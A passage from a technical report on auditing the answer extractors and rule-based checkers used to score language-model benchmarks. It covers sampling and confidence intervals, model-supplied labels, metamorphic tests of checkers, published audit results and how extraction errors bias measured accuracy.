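Few teams will read all 1,000 outputs in the worked example, so suppose an auditor labels only 200, at the verdict level. The checker credited 485 outputs and rejected 515. The auditor uses stratified sampling, drawing 100 outputs at random from each group. A typical draw would contain 99 correct outputs from the credited group and 23 from the rejected group.

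To estimate recall, the auditor scales the results from each sample up to the full size of its group. The credited group contains about 0.99 × 485 = 480 correct outputs and the rejected group about 0.23 × 515 = 118. Estimated recall is therefore 480/(480 + 118) = 0.80, which matches the true value. The precision estimate is 0.99 and needs no scaling because precision depends only on the credited group.

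Leaving out the weights would barely change recall here, since 99/(99 + 23) is 0.81, but only because the two groups happen to be nearly the same size. When the same checker grades the weaker model, which gets 10 per cent of the questions right, it credits 91 outputs and rejects 909. An auditor might label all 91 credited outputs and find 80 correct, then label a sample of 100 rejected outputs and find 2 correct. Recall appears to be 80/82, or 0.98, without weights, but scaling the 2 up to 18 to represent all 909 rejected outputs lowers it to 80/98, or 0.82.

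Stratifying also guarantees enough outputs of each kind. A simple random sample of 200 from the weaker model would contain only about 18 credited outputs, too few to estimate precision well.

Rare false positives are hard to find in a small sample. Only 5 of the 1,000 outputs in the worked example are incorrect and credited. A random sample of 200 would contain one of them on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Drawing 100 of the 485 credited outputs gives nearly the same odds. To estimate the false-positive rate, an auditor has to read many more credited outputs, or read the ones where a false match is most likely. If the program logs which rule it used, the auditor can group the outputs scored by the last-number rule, sample that group heavily, and weight the results by the group's true size.

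### How much a sample can establish

Suppose the auditor turns to extraction, draws 200 of the 800 returned answers, and finds that 190 are the stated answer. The estimated precision is 0.95, but another 200 would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 190 out of 200 it runs from 0.91 to 0.97. The sample can't distinguish an extractor that misreads one answer in thirty from one that misreads one in twelve.

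The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If all 200 answers were right, it would have zero width, wrongly implying that the extractor was perfect. The rule of three covers this case: after n cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is because an extractor with error rate e gets through n cases without an error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n. So 200 clean cases rule out error rates above roughly 1.5 per cent. If the auditor finds no false positives among 100 credited outputs, the limit is 3 per cent, or about 15 of the 485. As a share of the 400 incorrect outputs, that would be a false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent, nearly three times the true one.

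The uncertainty of a score depends on the number of cases in its denominator, which can be far smaller than the audit set. The lowest precision that Holtermann and colleagues report, 94.7 per cent, is for Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model they tested. They explain that the model gave so few correct answers that a single misclassified reply lowered the figure. With one error, that precision means 18 of the 19 replies credited as correct were right, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.75 to 0.99. The checker's precision on that model is therefore very uncertain, even though its accuracy there was 99.5 per cent.

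Most of the uncertainty in recall from a stratified sample comes from the rejected outputs, so most further labelling should go to that group. In the worked example, 23 of the 100 sampled rejected outputs were correct, which gives an interval of 16 to 32 per cent and puts recall between 0.74 and 0.85. For the weaker model, 2 out of 100 gives an interval of 0.5 to 7 per cent. Each percentage point of that model's rejected group represents about nine outputs, so recall could be between 0.56 and 0.94.

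None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the labels themselves.

### When a language model may supply the labels

A language model can label 100,000 outputs for less than it costs to have people label a few hundred. But its labels contain errors too, and an auditor needs to know how large those errors are before using the labels as ground truth. This requires having people label a sample first, without seeing the model's labels, and comparing the two sets.

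High agreement between a model's labels and human labels may not be enough for an audit. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a study of whether a model's internal states predict its success, used GPT-4o mini to label answers as correct or incorrect and compared its labels with those of paid annotators, who labelled a test set of 1,000 by hand. The two agreed on 90.9, 94.8 and 93.4 per cent of the answers in three mathematics datasets. The researchers call the model's labels generally reliable but advise caution in using them for evaluation. Auditors of an extractor should be more cautious still. If 7 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect extractor will appear to make errors on 7 per cent of outputs, and the auditor cannot tell it from one that really is 93 per cent accurate.

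The agreement between human and model labels also has to hold for the outputs being audited. The human labels in that study covered answers from Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini supplied all the labels for the second model, Mistral-7B, and the researchers advise caution with those results.

In *LogicSkills*, GPT-4o approved 95 of its own 100 extractions, and the human reviewer read only 10 of those 95 and reported no clear failures. At 95 per cent confidence, ten clean cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. The real rate is probably much lower, but the published accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent relies on GPT-4o having detected its own mistakes. The sample that people read should include plenty of cases where the labelling model found no errors.

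It is better to settle the human labels before comparing a model's labels with them. *Flaw or Artifact?* settled its human labels by majority vote, then measured how well a language-model judge matched them across different prompt templates. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a formal statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. If people and the model agree closely on a varied sample, the model can label the rest, and people can concentrate on the outputs where its label differs from the extractor's. They should still read some outputs where the model and extractor agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

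### Building test cases with known verdicts

An auditor can avoid labelling by constructing test cases whose correct verdicts are already known. If the reference answer is 1/2, for example, a checker that rejects 2/4 has made an error, because the two are equal. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right result. Researchers normally use it to test language models, but *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) uses it to test the checkers.

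Xin began with 4,990 answers. Most came from the answer keys of three mathematics datasets, GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and 2,000 were synthetic because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in the real keys. A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite. Some preserve the mathematical meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop, or by writing a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects one of these, it is a proven false negative. Others change the meaning, for example by adding one to the number, and accepting one of those is a proven false positive. For a third class, whether a failure counts as a defect depends on what the checker is for. A program that only compares expressions isn't meant to extract an answer from a LaTeX box, so Xin reports its failures on boxed answers separately and does not count them as defects.

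The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one set to look for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser descended from the DeepSeek-Math project, which compares answers after tidying the text. The fourth, which Xin calls a reference cascade, tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then a symbolic comparison. The results for meaning-preserving rewrites were:

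| Checker | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Verdict returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Reference cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

The second column shows that the checkers were tested on slightly different inputs, although Xin describes the range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent as a spread on identical inputs. Each checker was tested only on the forms it is claimed to handle, so the string normaliser, for instance, was not tested on sets or unreduced fractions. Excluding the synthetic answers narrows the range to 57.5 to 88.3 per cent. It also makes the reference cascade and the string normaliser change places at the top, although Xin writes that the ordering is preserved. The differences between checkers are large either way. The two configurations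 of Math-Verify gave opposite verdicts on 49.9 per cent of the pairs that both judged, so naming Math-Verify alone does not tell readers how a paper's outputs were scored.

The last column separates rejections from crashes. The reference cascade never rejected a meaning-preserving rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction, because its parser raised an error. Counting crashes as rejections would suggest that its comparison rules are too strict, when the fault is in the parser. With meaning-changing rewrites, counting them that way would make a checker that crashes on everything look perfect, since it would never accept a wrong answer. Xin therefore reports coverage alongside the error rates and leaves the rate blank for any form on which a checker returned no verdict.

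Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of Math-Verify's rejections in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1 per cent in the plain one. Both configurations accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Hugging Face, which maintains Math-Verify, had attributed a standard evaluation program's failures on its own reference answers to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's result suggests that many of these failures come from whitespace and punctuation, which are far easier to fix.

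That share depends a good deal on the design of the test, though. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 15,704 of the 31,266 rewrites given to the LaTeX configuration, about half. The configuration rejected 37.2 per cent of these and 37.5 per cent of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets, so they contributed just 3.8 per cent of the failures. With equal numbers of each, the two forms would have produced about the same number of failures.

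Among the meaning-changing rewrites, the clearest finding came from wrong answers that differ from the reference by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The reference cascade rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. This happened because the cascade allows a relative difference of 0.01 per cent, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. The cascade accepted 16.0 per cent of these wrong answers overall, but that average doesn't show that acceptance depended on the size of the reference answer. An audit of grade-school problems with small answers would have missed the fault.

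A constructed test finds only the faults its author thought to include. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected obvious alterations in an initial audit, and warns that such tests "can overstate reliability". After freezing the code, the researchers ran 1,200 more cases with labels fixed in advance, and the verifier's verdict differed from the label in 9. In two of these, it accepted a circuit output altered by a single unit, a change within its stated tolerance, much like 10,001 in Xin's cascade.

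The rewrites can also be faulty. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied the method to language models and reports a manual check of 967 apparent failures. Only 62 per cent were genuine, and the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty rewrite. Xin's labels are more likely to be correct, because rewriting a fraction without changing its meaning is much easier than rewriting a sentence. But rewriting a fraction can still make a correct answer wrong, as when 1/2 becomes 2/4 and the question asks for the lowest terms.

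Most of Xin's rewrites change the answer string, so they test normalisation and comparison more than the search for the answer. An auditor can test the search by placing a known answer in different sentences. For example, "The answer is 0.5 litres, down from 3" and "Of the 3 litres, 0.5 remain" both state 0.5, but an extractor that takes the last number fails on the first and passes on the second.

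A constructed test can't show how often each form occurs in real outputs. Xin states this limit and does not estimate the effect on any model's score, but also calls the measured error rates a lower bound on the losses in real outputs. That doesn't follow, because a model that never puts a full stop after its answer loses no score to a checker that rejects full stops, however badly the checker does in the test. If 5 per cent of a model's correct answers had the kinds of stray spacing or punctuation in Xin's test, in the same proportions, the LaTeX configuration would reject 37.2 per cent of those and recall would fall by about two points. If half of them did, recall would fall by nearly nineteen points.

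## What audits of widely used extractors have found

Other auditors have tested checkers on real model outputs, each with a trusted label. Some audits examine extraction and others verdicts, so their figures aren't interchangeable.

### Mathematics

Huang and colleagues audited verdicts, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning in mathematics. They collected 2,000 responses per dataset from four models. Two of the models write short solutions, and the other two, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before answering. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses as correct or incorrect. To check its labels, two people independently marked 1,000 responses, 200 of them from a fifth dataset on general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o was high (kappa 0.93).

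The researchers then ran three open-source checkers on responses from the larger of the two long-reasoning models. The checker in VERL, a reinforcement-learning library, mostly compares strings. The Qwen-Math checker and Math-Verify also parse LaTeX, so they can recognise some equal expressions in different notation. Their recall was:

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
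|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was close to 1 throughout. The lowest in mathematics was 0.988, for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, and the lowest in general science was 0.98. The VERL checker performed much like the one in the worked example (precision 0.99, recall 0.80) on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets for these checkers.

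If a checker almost never marks a wrong answer correct, the accuracy it measures is roughly the model's true accuracy multiplied by the checker's recall. If a model gets 60 per cent of the Skywork-OR1 questions right, its measured accuracy will be about 47 per cent with the VERL checker and about 53 per cent with Math-Verify. Two teams could publish these different scores for the same model and both describe their method as rule-based checking.

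The paper quotes several recall averages that cover different data. The 86 per cent in its introduction matches the VERL checker's mean over the four mathematics datasets, where Qwen-Math and Math-Verify average 92 and 93 per cent. The claim that rule-based checkers reject 14 per cent of correct answers therefore describes VERL, the simplest of the three. The introduction's 84 per cent for the Skywork-OR1 dataset is the average of all three checkers, and the 0.92 in the results section is Math-Verify's average on the two long-reasoning models.

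Most of the lost recall comes from answers that are equal to the reference but written differently. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The two are equal, but a program can recognize this only if it can interpret the notation for combinations. Huang and colleagues attribute the much lower recall in general science to answers that are more varied and less structured.

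Math-Verify's recall was also lower for the long-reasoning models than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only the stronger models solve the complex questions, which have the answers that checkers misjudge. Recall can therefore fall without any change in the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 98 per cent of correct answers that are short numbers and 60 per cent of those that are long expressions. If long expressions make up 5 per cent of a weak model's correct answers, recall is 0.96. If they make up 20 per cent of a strong model's, recall is 0.90. This report's worked example keeps recall at 0.80 for both strong and weak models, which is probably too simple for hard mathematics.

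The long-reasoning models may also write their answers differently. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them answer correctly would show how much of the drop comes from that difference.

The same experiments also allow an estimate of how many rejections were mistaken. Huang and colleagues had several language models recheck the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, with random guessing as a baseline. Because random guesses don't depend on whether a response is correct, their precision roughly equals the share of rejected responses that were correct. That precision was 0.24 on MATH, 0.07 on DeepscaleR and 0.18 on each of the other two datasets. So about a quarter of the rejections on MATH were mistaken, even though Math-Verify accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers there. The share was probably this high because the model that produced the responses made few real errors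 on that dataset.

This audit mainly tests the comparison of extracted answers with reference answers. GPT-4o's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and an "extracted answer", but not the full response, and the human annotators followed the same instructions. If an extraction step had already picked up an intermediate number, the annotators would have judged that number and marked the response incorrect, even if it ended with the right answer. Recall over the whole path from response to verdict could therefore be lower than the audit's figures. Label errors might also account for the difference between 0.86 and 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, where GPT-4o agreed slightly less with the human annotators (kappa 0.91), but they are far too rare to explain a recall of 0.35.

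### Plain answers in unexpected formatting

Recall can also be low when the answers are simple. For *EuroLLM-22B*, a human annotator judged 100 outputs from each of three models on each of four benchmarks: three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA) and GSM8K. Every prompt included an instruction to finish with "the answer is X", and regular expressions then parsed the reply.

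The EuroLLM team published only correlations and accuracies, but the number of errors of each kind follows from the two together. The correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels is

(a − rh) / √(r(1 − r)h(1 − h))

where r is the share of outputs that the parser credits, h is the share that the person marks correct, and a is the share that both do. On GSM8K, the parser credited 57 of Llama-3.3-70B's 100 outputs and the annotator marked 92 correct. If all 57 were among the 92, the correlation would be 0.34. If just one of them were wrong, it would be 0.27. The published value is 0.34, so the parser credited no wrong answers. The same calculation gives the same result for all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, which means that precision was 1 throughout. Recall was:

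| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In total, the parser credited 757 of the 885 correct outputs and none of the 315 incorrect ones, so its recall was 0.86. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate on outputs like these is probably below 1 per cent. Each cell covers at most 93 correct outputs, so the recall estimates for individual cells are rough. For example, Llama's recall of 0.62 on GSM8K has a Wilson interval of 0.52 to 0.71.

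For every model, the parser's recall is lowest on GSM8K. The answers there are plain numbers that need no algebra to compare, so the parser most likely failed to find them. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes this to models putting their answers in bold, italics or boxes that the parser's patterns did not cover. Gemma kept more closely to the phrase the prompt requested. The three models scored 57, 59 and 82 per cent on GSM8K according to the parser, but 92, 90 and 93 per cent according to the annotator's labels.

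The parser probably returned nothing in most of the missed cases. If it had often extracted the wrong letter, some would have matched the key by chance, and at least a few of the 290 incorrect multiple-choice outputs would have received credit.

The EuroLLM team also had three large language models judge the same outputs and averaged their verdicts. The resulting accuracies were all within two percentage points of the annotator's, with correlations above 0.96. Unlike the parser, the judges sometimes overestimated accuracy, such as by putting Gemma at 61 per cent on MMLU-Pro when the annotator's figure was 59. The team chose model judges over rules for all its benchmarks except translation.

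### Multiple choice, from 2024 to 2025

An earlier audit found regular expressions considerably less accurate. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, tested the extraction rules built into evaluation frameworks, the shared programs that run many benchmarks in a standard way. People labelled the stated answers in 4,482 responses from eight models, covering 11 tasks with lettered options, short texts, category labels or mathematical answers. The rules in the best framework correctly extracted the stated answer from 74.4 per cent of the responses. The smallest version of xFinder, a language model the researchers trained for the same job, did so for 93.4 per cent.

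Yu and colleagues also report that Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3 per cent on GSM8K with one framework, 77.0 with another and 2.2 with a third. With xFinder it scored 80.2. The 2.2 per cent can only be a failure of the evaluation program, and anyone who knew the model would notice it. The gap between 77.0 and 80.3 is much easier to mistake for a real difference.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, a separate group (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) later compared xFinder with rules written for the task. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, with four prompts. Four doctoral students extracted the answers from 1,000 outputs by hand, 250 for each prompt. The students saw the question, the options and the output, but not the correct answer or the name of the model. For each output, they recorded a letter or marked that it gave no valid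 answer. Agreement in the table is measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Prompt | Regular expressions and people | xFinder (8B) and people | Between people | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 16 of 250 |
| Reason first, then "Answer: [label]" | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 29 of 250 |
| "Answer: [label]" only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 5 of 250 |
| Solved examples first | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 8 of 250 |

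When the prompt fixed the answer format and the model did not reason first, regular expressions agreed with human annotators about as well as xFinder did, and nearly as well as a second annotator did. Their agreement dropped when the model reasoned first, even though that prompt also asked for "Answer: [label]" at the end. If the four letters are about equally common, a kappa of 0.84 means that the regular expressions and the annotators agreed on roughly 88 per cent of the outputs.

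These results don't contradict the 74.4 per cent in *xFinder*, because the two audits tested different rules on different material. Yu and colleagues tested general-purpose rules on outputs the rules weren't written for. Molfese and colleagues tuned 18 patterns to fit a sample of their models' answers. That should make the rules work better, but it would also inflate the result if the audit included any of the sampled answers.

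The 18 patterns still have obvious weaknesses. The program tries them in order and keeps the first match, and the loosest ones accept any capital letter after the word "is". Longer reasoning gives such a pattern more chances to match too early. In one output, the model declares each option correct in turn, so a rule that keeps the first match will return A.

Part of the disagreement also depends on what counts as a stated answer. One output contains reasoning that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which is option A, but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". Under the annotators' rules, this output has no valid answer because its reasoning and conclusion conflict. If a model's final answer counted as its stated answer, B would be the correct extraction. The annotators found conflicting answers in 11 of the 250 outputs that began with reasoning. If the extraction rules returned a letter for all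 11, this choice of convention would explain about a third of the disagreement.

Molfese and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, because a strict format makes the answer easy to extract but may lower accuracy by leaving the model less room to reason. Their scores on the full benchmark show that the choice of extractor can hide this effect. With regular expressions, average accuracy across the eight models is 57.7 per cent for the format-only prompt and 57.6 per cent for the prompt that asks for reasoning first. With xFinder, the averages are 57.9 and 60.3 per cent. A team that used only regular expressions would conclude that reasoning makes no difference on average and that it harms Llama-2-7B, whose score falls from 43.1 to 37.7. With xFinder, that model's score rises slightly, from 43.3 to 43.7.

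The effect also depends on the subject. With xFinder as the extractor, dropping the format instruction raised accuracy by 2.5 points in science, technology and mathematics but made little difference in the humanities.

Some of the extra accuracy that xFinder finds may not be real. When annotators marked an output as having no valid answer, xFinder often assigned it a letter anyway. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 outputs in which the reasoning supports one option and the conclusion names another, and the 8-billion-parameter xFinder flagged only 1.9 per cent of them as invalid. They also gave both versions text that began "The correct option is:" and then listed all the options, which should have produced no answer. The larger version chose a letter in 15.3 per cent of cases, and about three quarters of those letters were correct. The smaller version chose a letter in 96.9 per cent of cases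 but was right less than a quarter of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The larger version was apparently answering the question itself, so it could credit a model with an answer the model never gave. Outputs with no valid answer were most common when the models reasoned before answering, so this fault would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

In an audit since 2024, regular expressions did well where researchers had fitted them to the outputs and asked for a short, fixed format. General-purpose judges also appear to have improved. Yu and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts at 84.2 per cent accuracy, and the correlations in *EuroLLM-22B* imply much higher accuracy for its three judges, although the tasks and prompts were different.

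### An easy task for fixed rules

Holtermann and colleagues report the strongest result for regular expressions, an accuracy of at least 98 per cent on replies about time zones. They reached it without prescribing a format for the models' replies, because they did not want a correct answer to lose credit for a small departure from an expected layout.

The task suited fixed rules for other reasons. A clock time such as "02:17 AM" is easy to recognise in running text and has few equivalent forms. A program calculated the correct answer to each question, so the answer key was as reliable as the program's time-zone data. The replies were at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which left little room for digressions. The rules had to handle only four question templates and eight familiar models. A general-purpose checker that grades competition mathematics has none of these advantages.

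The published table is captioned as covering 100 replies per model, but an accuracy of 99.5 per cent requires at least 200, and all the figures fit 200. If so, the time-zone rules wrongly credited about 10 replies and wrongly rejected about 12 across the eight models, a nearly even split. The parser in *EuroLLM-22B* made far more errors, wrongly rejecting 128 outputs and wrongly crediting none.

A possible reason is that each question gives a date and a time, and in one of the four templates that time is also the correct answer. If a reply repeats the time and then wrongly converts it to UTC, a rule that searches for the correct time could still find it and give credit.

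### Why most errors are rejections

In the mathematics audit and in *EuroLLM-22B*, nearly all the errors were rejections of correct answers. This is because a checker gives credit only when the extracted string matches one particular answer, and most faults prevent a match.

The protection is weaker when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose an extractor misreads one output in ten, returning a different answer at random, and the model gets 60 per cent of the questions right.

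| Possible answers | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.90 | about 0 | about 1.00 |
| Four options | 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.98 |
| Two options | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Every misreading of a wrong answer earns credit when a question has two options, whereas with four options it can produce any of the other three letters, only one of which is correct.

Loose comparison rules can produce false credits even with numbers, as in Xin's audit, where 10,001 and 10,000 were treated as equal. Language-model extractors can also produce false credits, as when xFinder returns an answer that was not given in the output.

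## What low and moderate scores say about faithfulness

When xFinder assigns a letter to an output that states none, the results file gains an answer the model never gave. Low precision at the extraction level means the file holds many such entries, and low recall means it is missing answers the model did give. Recording a different letter from the one the model gave lowers both figures. How much harm these errors do depends on how researchers use the file.

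### Answers the model never gave

Extraction errors distort consistency studies most, because these studies compare a model's answers with each other and have no reference answer to filter out stray strings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) puts each question to a model in several wordings and counts the model as inconsistent on that question if at least two distinct answers come back, so a single misreading can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question, each question has ten wordings, and the extractor misreads 5 per cent of answers at random. The probability of reading all ten answers correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the model would look inconsistent on about 40 per cent of the questions. The paper also compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across the paraphrases. This measure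 would be less sensitive to extraction errors, with a mismatch rate of only about 5 per cent, because scattered misreadings rarely change a majority.

Repeated misreadings have the opposite effect. The Kaggle function that Peter and colleagues examined always turns "2.000" into 2, so ten French answers of "2.000" (two thousand) would all be recorded as the same wrong number. A rule that keeps extracting the same number from the question could also make an inconsistent model look consistent.

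Studies of changed answers have a similar weakness. *Who Flips?* (2026) shows models a counterargument and measures how often they abandon an initially correct answer. The rate ranges from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Starting from correct answers keeps most misread first answers out of the sample, but a misread second answer would count as a flip. These errors would inflate the rate most for the most stable models. If an extractor misread 5 per cent of second answers, a true rate of about 13 per cent would appear as 17.5 per cent, while a rate near 97 per cent would hardly change.

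*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks a model's answer through its reasoning and reports about three transient flips per trace, in which the answer changes and soon reverts. An isolated misreading by the extractor produces the same pattern. If the extractor misread one reading in twenty, a trace with 40 readings would gain about two false flips.

An analysis of error types uses only the answers marked wrong, where misreadings are more common. In the worked example, the checker rejected 315 of the 800 answers the extractor returned. The model really gave 280 of those, and the extractor misread the other 35. Precision is therefore 0.89 over the rejected answers, compared with 0.95 over all returned answers. Precision over the rejected answers would be even lower for a stronger model, which makes fewer real errors.

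Psychological questionnaires have no right answers, so only an extraction-level audit can test how researchers score them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that its regular expressions succeeded on at least 98 of the 100 outputs the researchers read for each model. The researchers rightly counted a missing value as a success when the model had refused to answer, because the file should then show no answer. If the errors are random, an error rate of 2 per cent barely changes the average over a questionnaire. In the study with ten wordings of each question, the same rate would make a consistent model look inconsistent on 18 per cent of the questions.

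Some pipelines deliberately add false answers. Nowak and colleagues, following MMLU-Pro, replace an unreadable answer with a random option. This has little effect on an average score if it happens rarely, and most of their models matched the first extraction rule on over 95 per cent of outputs. But random letters make a model look less consistent and make any real preference for a particular letter look weaker.

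### Answers missing from the record

Low recall often biases the sample as well as shrinking it, because the answers an extractor misses often differ from those it finds. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, 47 per cent of the parser's failures were outputs with contradictory answers. A consistency study that dropped these outputs would lose the cases in which the model visibly contradicted itself.

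Counting missing answers as incorrect creates a different problem for studies of whether models can judge their own answers. A model that is rightly confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the extractor finds nothing. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) is one such study, but the effect there must be small. Only 5,237 of its 345,600 multiple-choice responses (1.5 per cent) had no extractable option, and no model's share exceeded 4.2 per cent. Across question languages, the share ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 per cent, so missing answers could shift a comparison between two languages by at most 2.3 points.

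*Persona Non Grata* (2026), which measures how unstable models become when they answer multiple-choice questions in an assigned persona, also marks unreadable responses as incorrect. The researchers report the share of such responses by model, temperature and prompt format, and conclude that it is too small to explain the instability they found. That share doesn't include misread answers, so this check addresses only missing ones.

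Precision alone doesn't measure these losses, and the same problem arises in evaluating generated text. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) scores model-written explanations of Formula 1 race strategy rather than answer extractors. A program splits each explanation into claims and checks them against timing data. Precision is the share of claims that the data support, and recall is the share of relevant facts that the explanation states. A model that states only one correct fact therefore has a precision of 1, even if it omits other relevant facts.

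In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.89, but its answers included only 46 per cent of the relevant facts, and it came last on F1 with 0.61. Claude-sonnet-4-6 had the highest F1, 0.83, with a lower precision of 0.82. The second-placed model's F1 was only 0.04 higher than grok-4.3's. The reversal was smaller in the other two languages, and in English grok-4.3 had a recall of 0.84 and the highest F1 of the six. But precision and F1 ranked the models differently in all three languages, which is enough to support Santillana's argument that precision favours answers that include few facts.

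Santillana also describes how a fault in the scoring program can look like low recall. When the claim extraction service hit its rate limits, the program silently recorded failed extractions as zeros, and two models swapped ranks until the outputs were scored again. The study has no human judge, so its absolute figures are less reliable than its general point.

### Right verdicts from wrong readings

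An audit of verdicts can miss most misreadings. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of numerical questions correctly, and the extractor returns a stray number from half of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checker wrongly rejects 50 of the 100 correct ones and rightly rejects all 900 incorrect ones. So 95 per cent of the verdicts are right, although the extractor misread half the outputs.

Verdict-level recall would be 0.50 in this case and would expose the fault. But suppose the model in the worked example states its correct answers neatly and rambles when it gives wrong ones. The extractor recovers all 600 correct answers and misreads all 350 wrong ones. If no stray number matches the reference, verdict-level precision and recall are both 1. Extraction-level precision is 600/950, or 0.63, even if the extractor abstains on all 50 outputs that state no answer. The model's measured accuracy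 would be correct, but an analysis of its errors would be worthless.

With lettered options, chance matches can make measured accuracy look right even when the extractor often misreads answers. For example, a model might answer a quarter of its four-option questions correctly, while the extractor misreads half of its letters and returns one of the other three at random. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checker would credit 125 of the 250 correct ones and 125 of the 375 wrong ones that were misread. Measured accuracy would be 25 per cent, the same as the true figure, although half the credited outputs would be wrong.

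### How far measured accuracy departs from the truth

Precision and recall together determine how wrong a total is. The correct outputs that the checker credits equal recall times the number of truly correct outputs. They also equal precision times the number of credited outputs. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the total number of outputs gives

measured accuracy = true accuracy × recall / precision.

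In the worked example, this gives 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.485, the score the checker reported. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) rearrange the same relation to find the share of positive test results that are true. For the extractor that misread half its letters, precision and recall are both 0.50, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out in the reported score.

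Like precision, the ratio of recall to precision changes with the model. The checker in the worked example understates the accuracy of a model that gets 60 per cent right, but it reports 2 per cent for a model that gets 1 per cent right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true accuracy at which the bias changes sign as f / (f + 1 − R), where f is the false-positive rate and R is recall. For this checker, it is 5.9 per cent. In their example, a language-model judge that accepts 30 per cent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent.

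F1 can't show the direction of the bias, because swapping precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged. The table compares three checkers, each with an F1 of 0.70 on 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are correct.

| Precision | Recall | Outputs credited | Measured accuracy | Measured / true | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.54 | 215 | 21.5% | 0.54 | 185 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 | 240 |
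| 0.54 | 1.00 | 743 | 74.3% | 1.86 | 343 |

The checker with precision and recall both at 0.70 reports the right total, but it makes more errors than the strict checker. It rejects 120 correct outputs and accepts 120 incorrect ones. A researcher who used its verdicts to study which questions the model fails would be misled about nearly a quarter of the questions.

The total is also right only for this model. The checker's false-positive rate is 120/600, or 0.20. If its error rates stay the same, it will report 50 per cent for a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent and 30 per cent for one with a true accuracy of 20 per cent. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 20 because the checker's J is 0.50.

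### Correcting a score with known error rates

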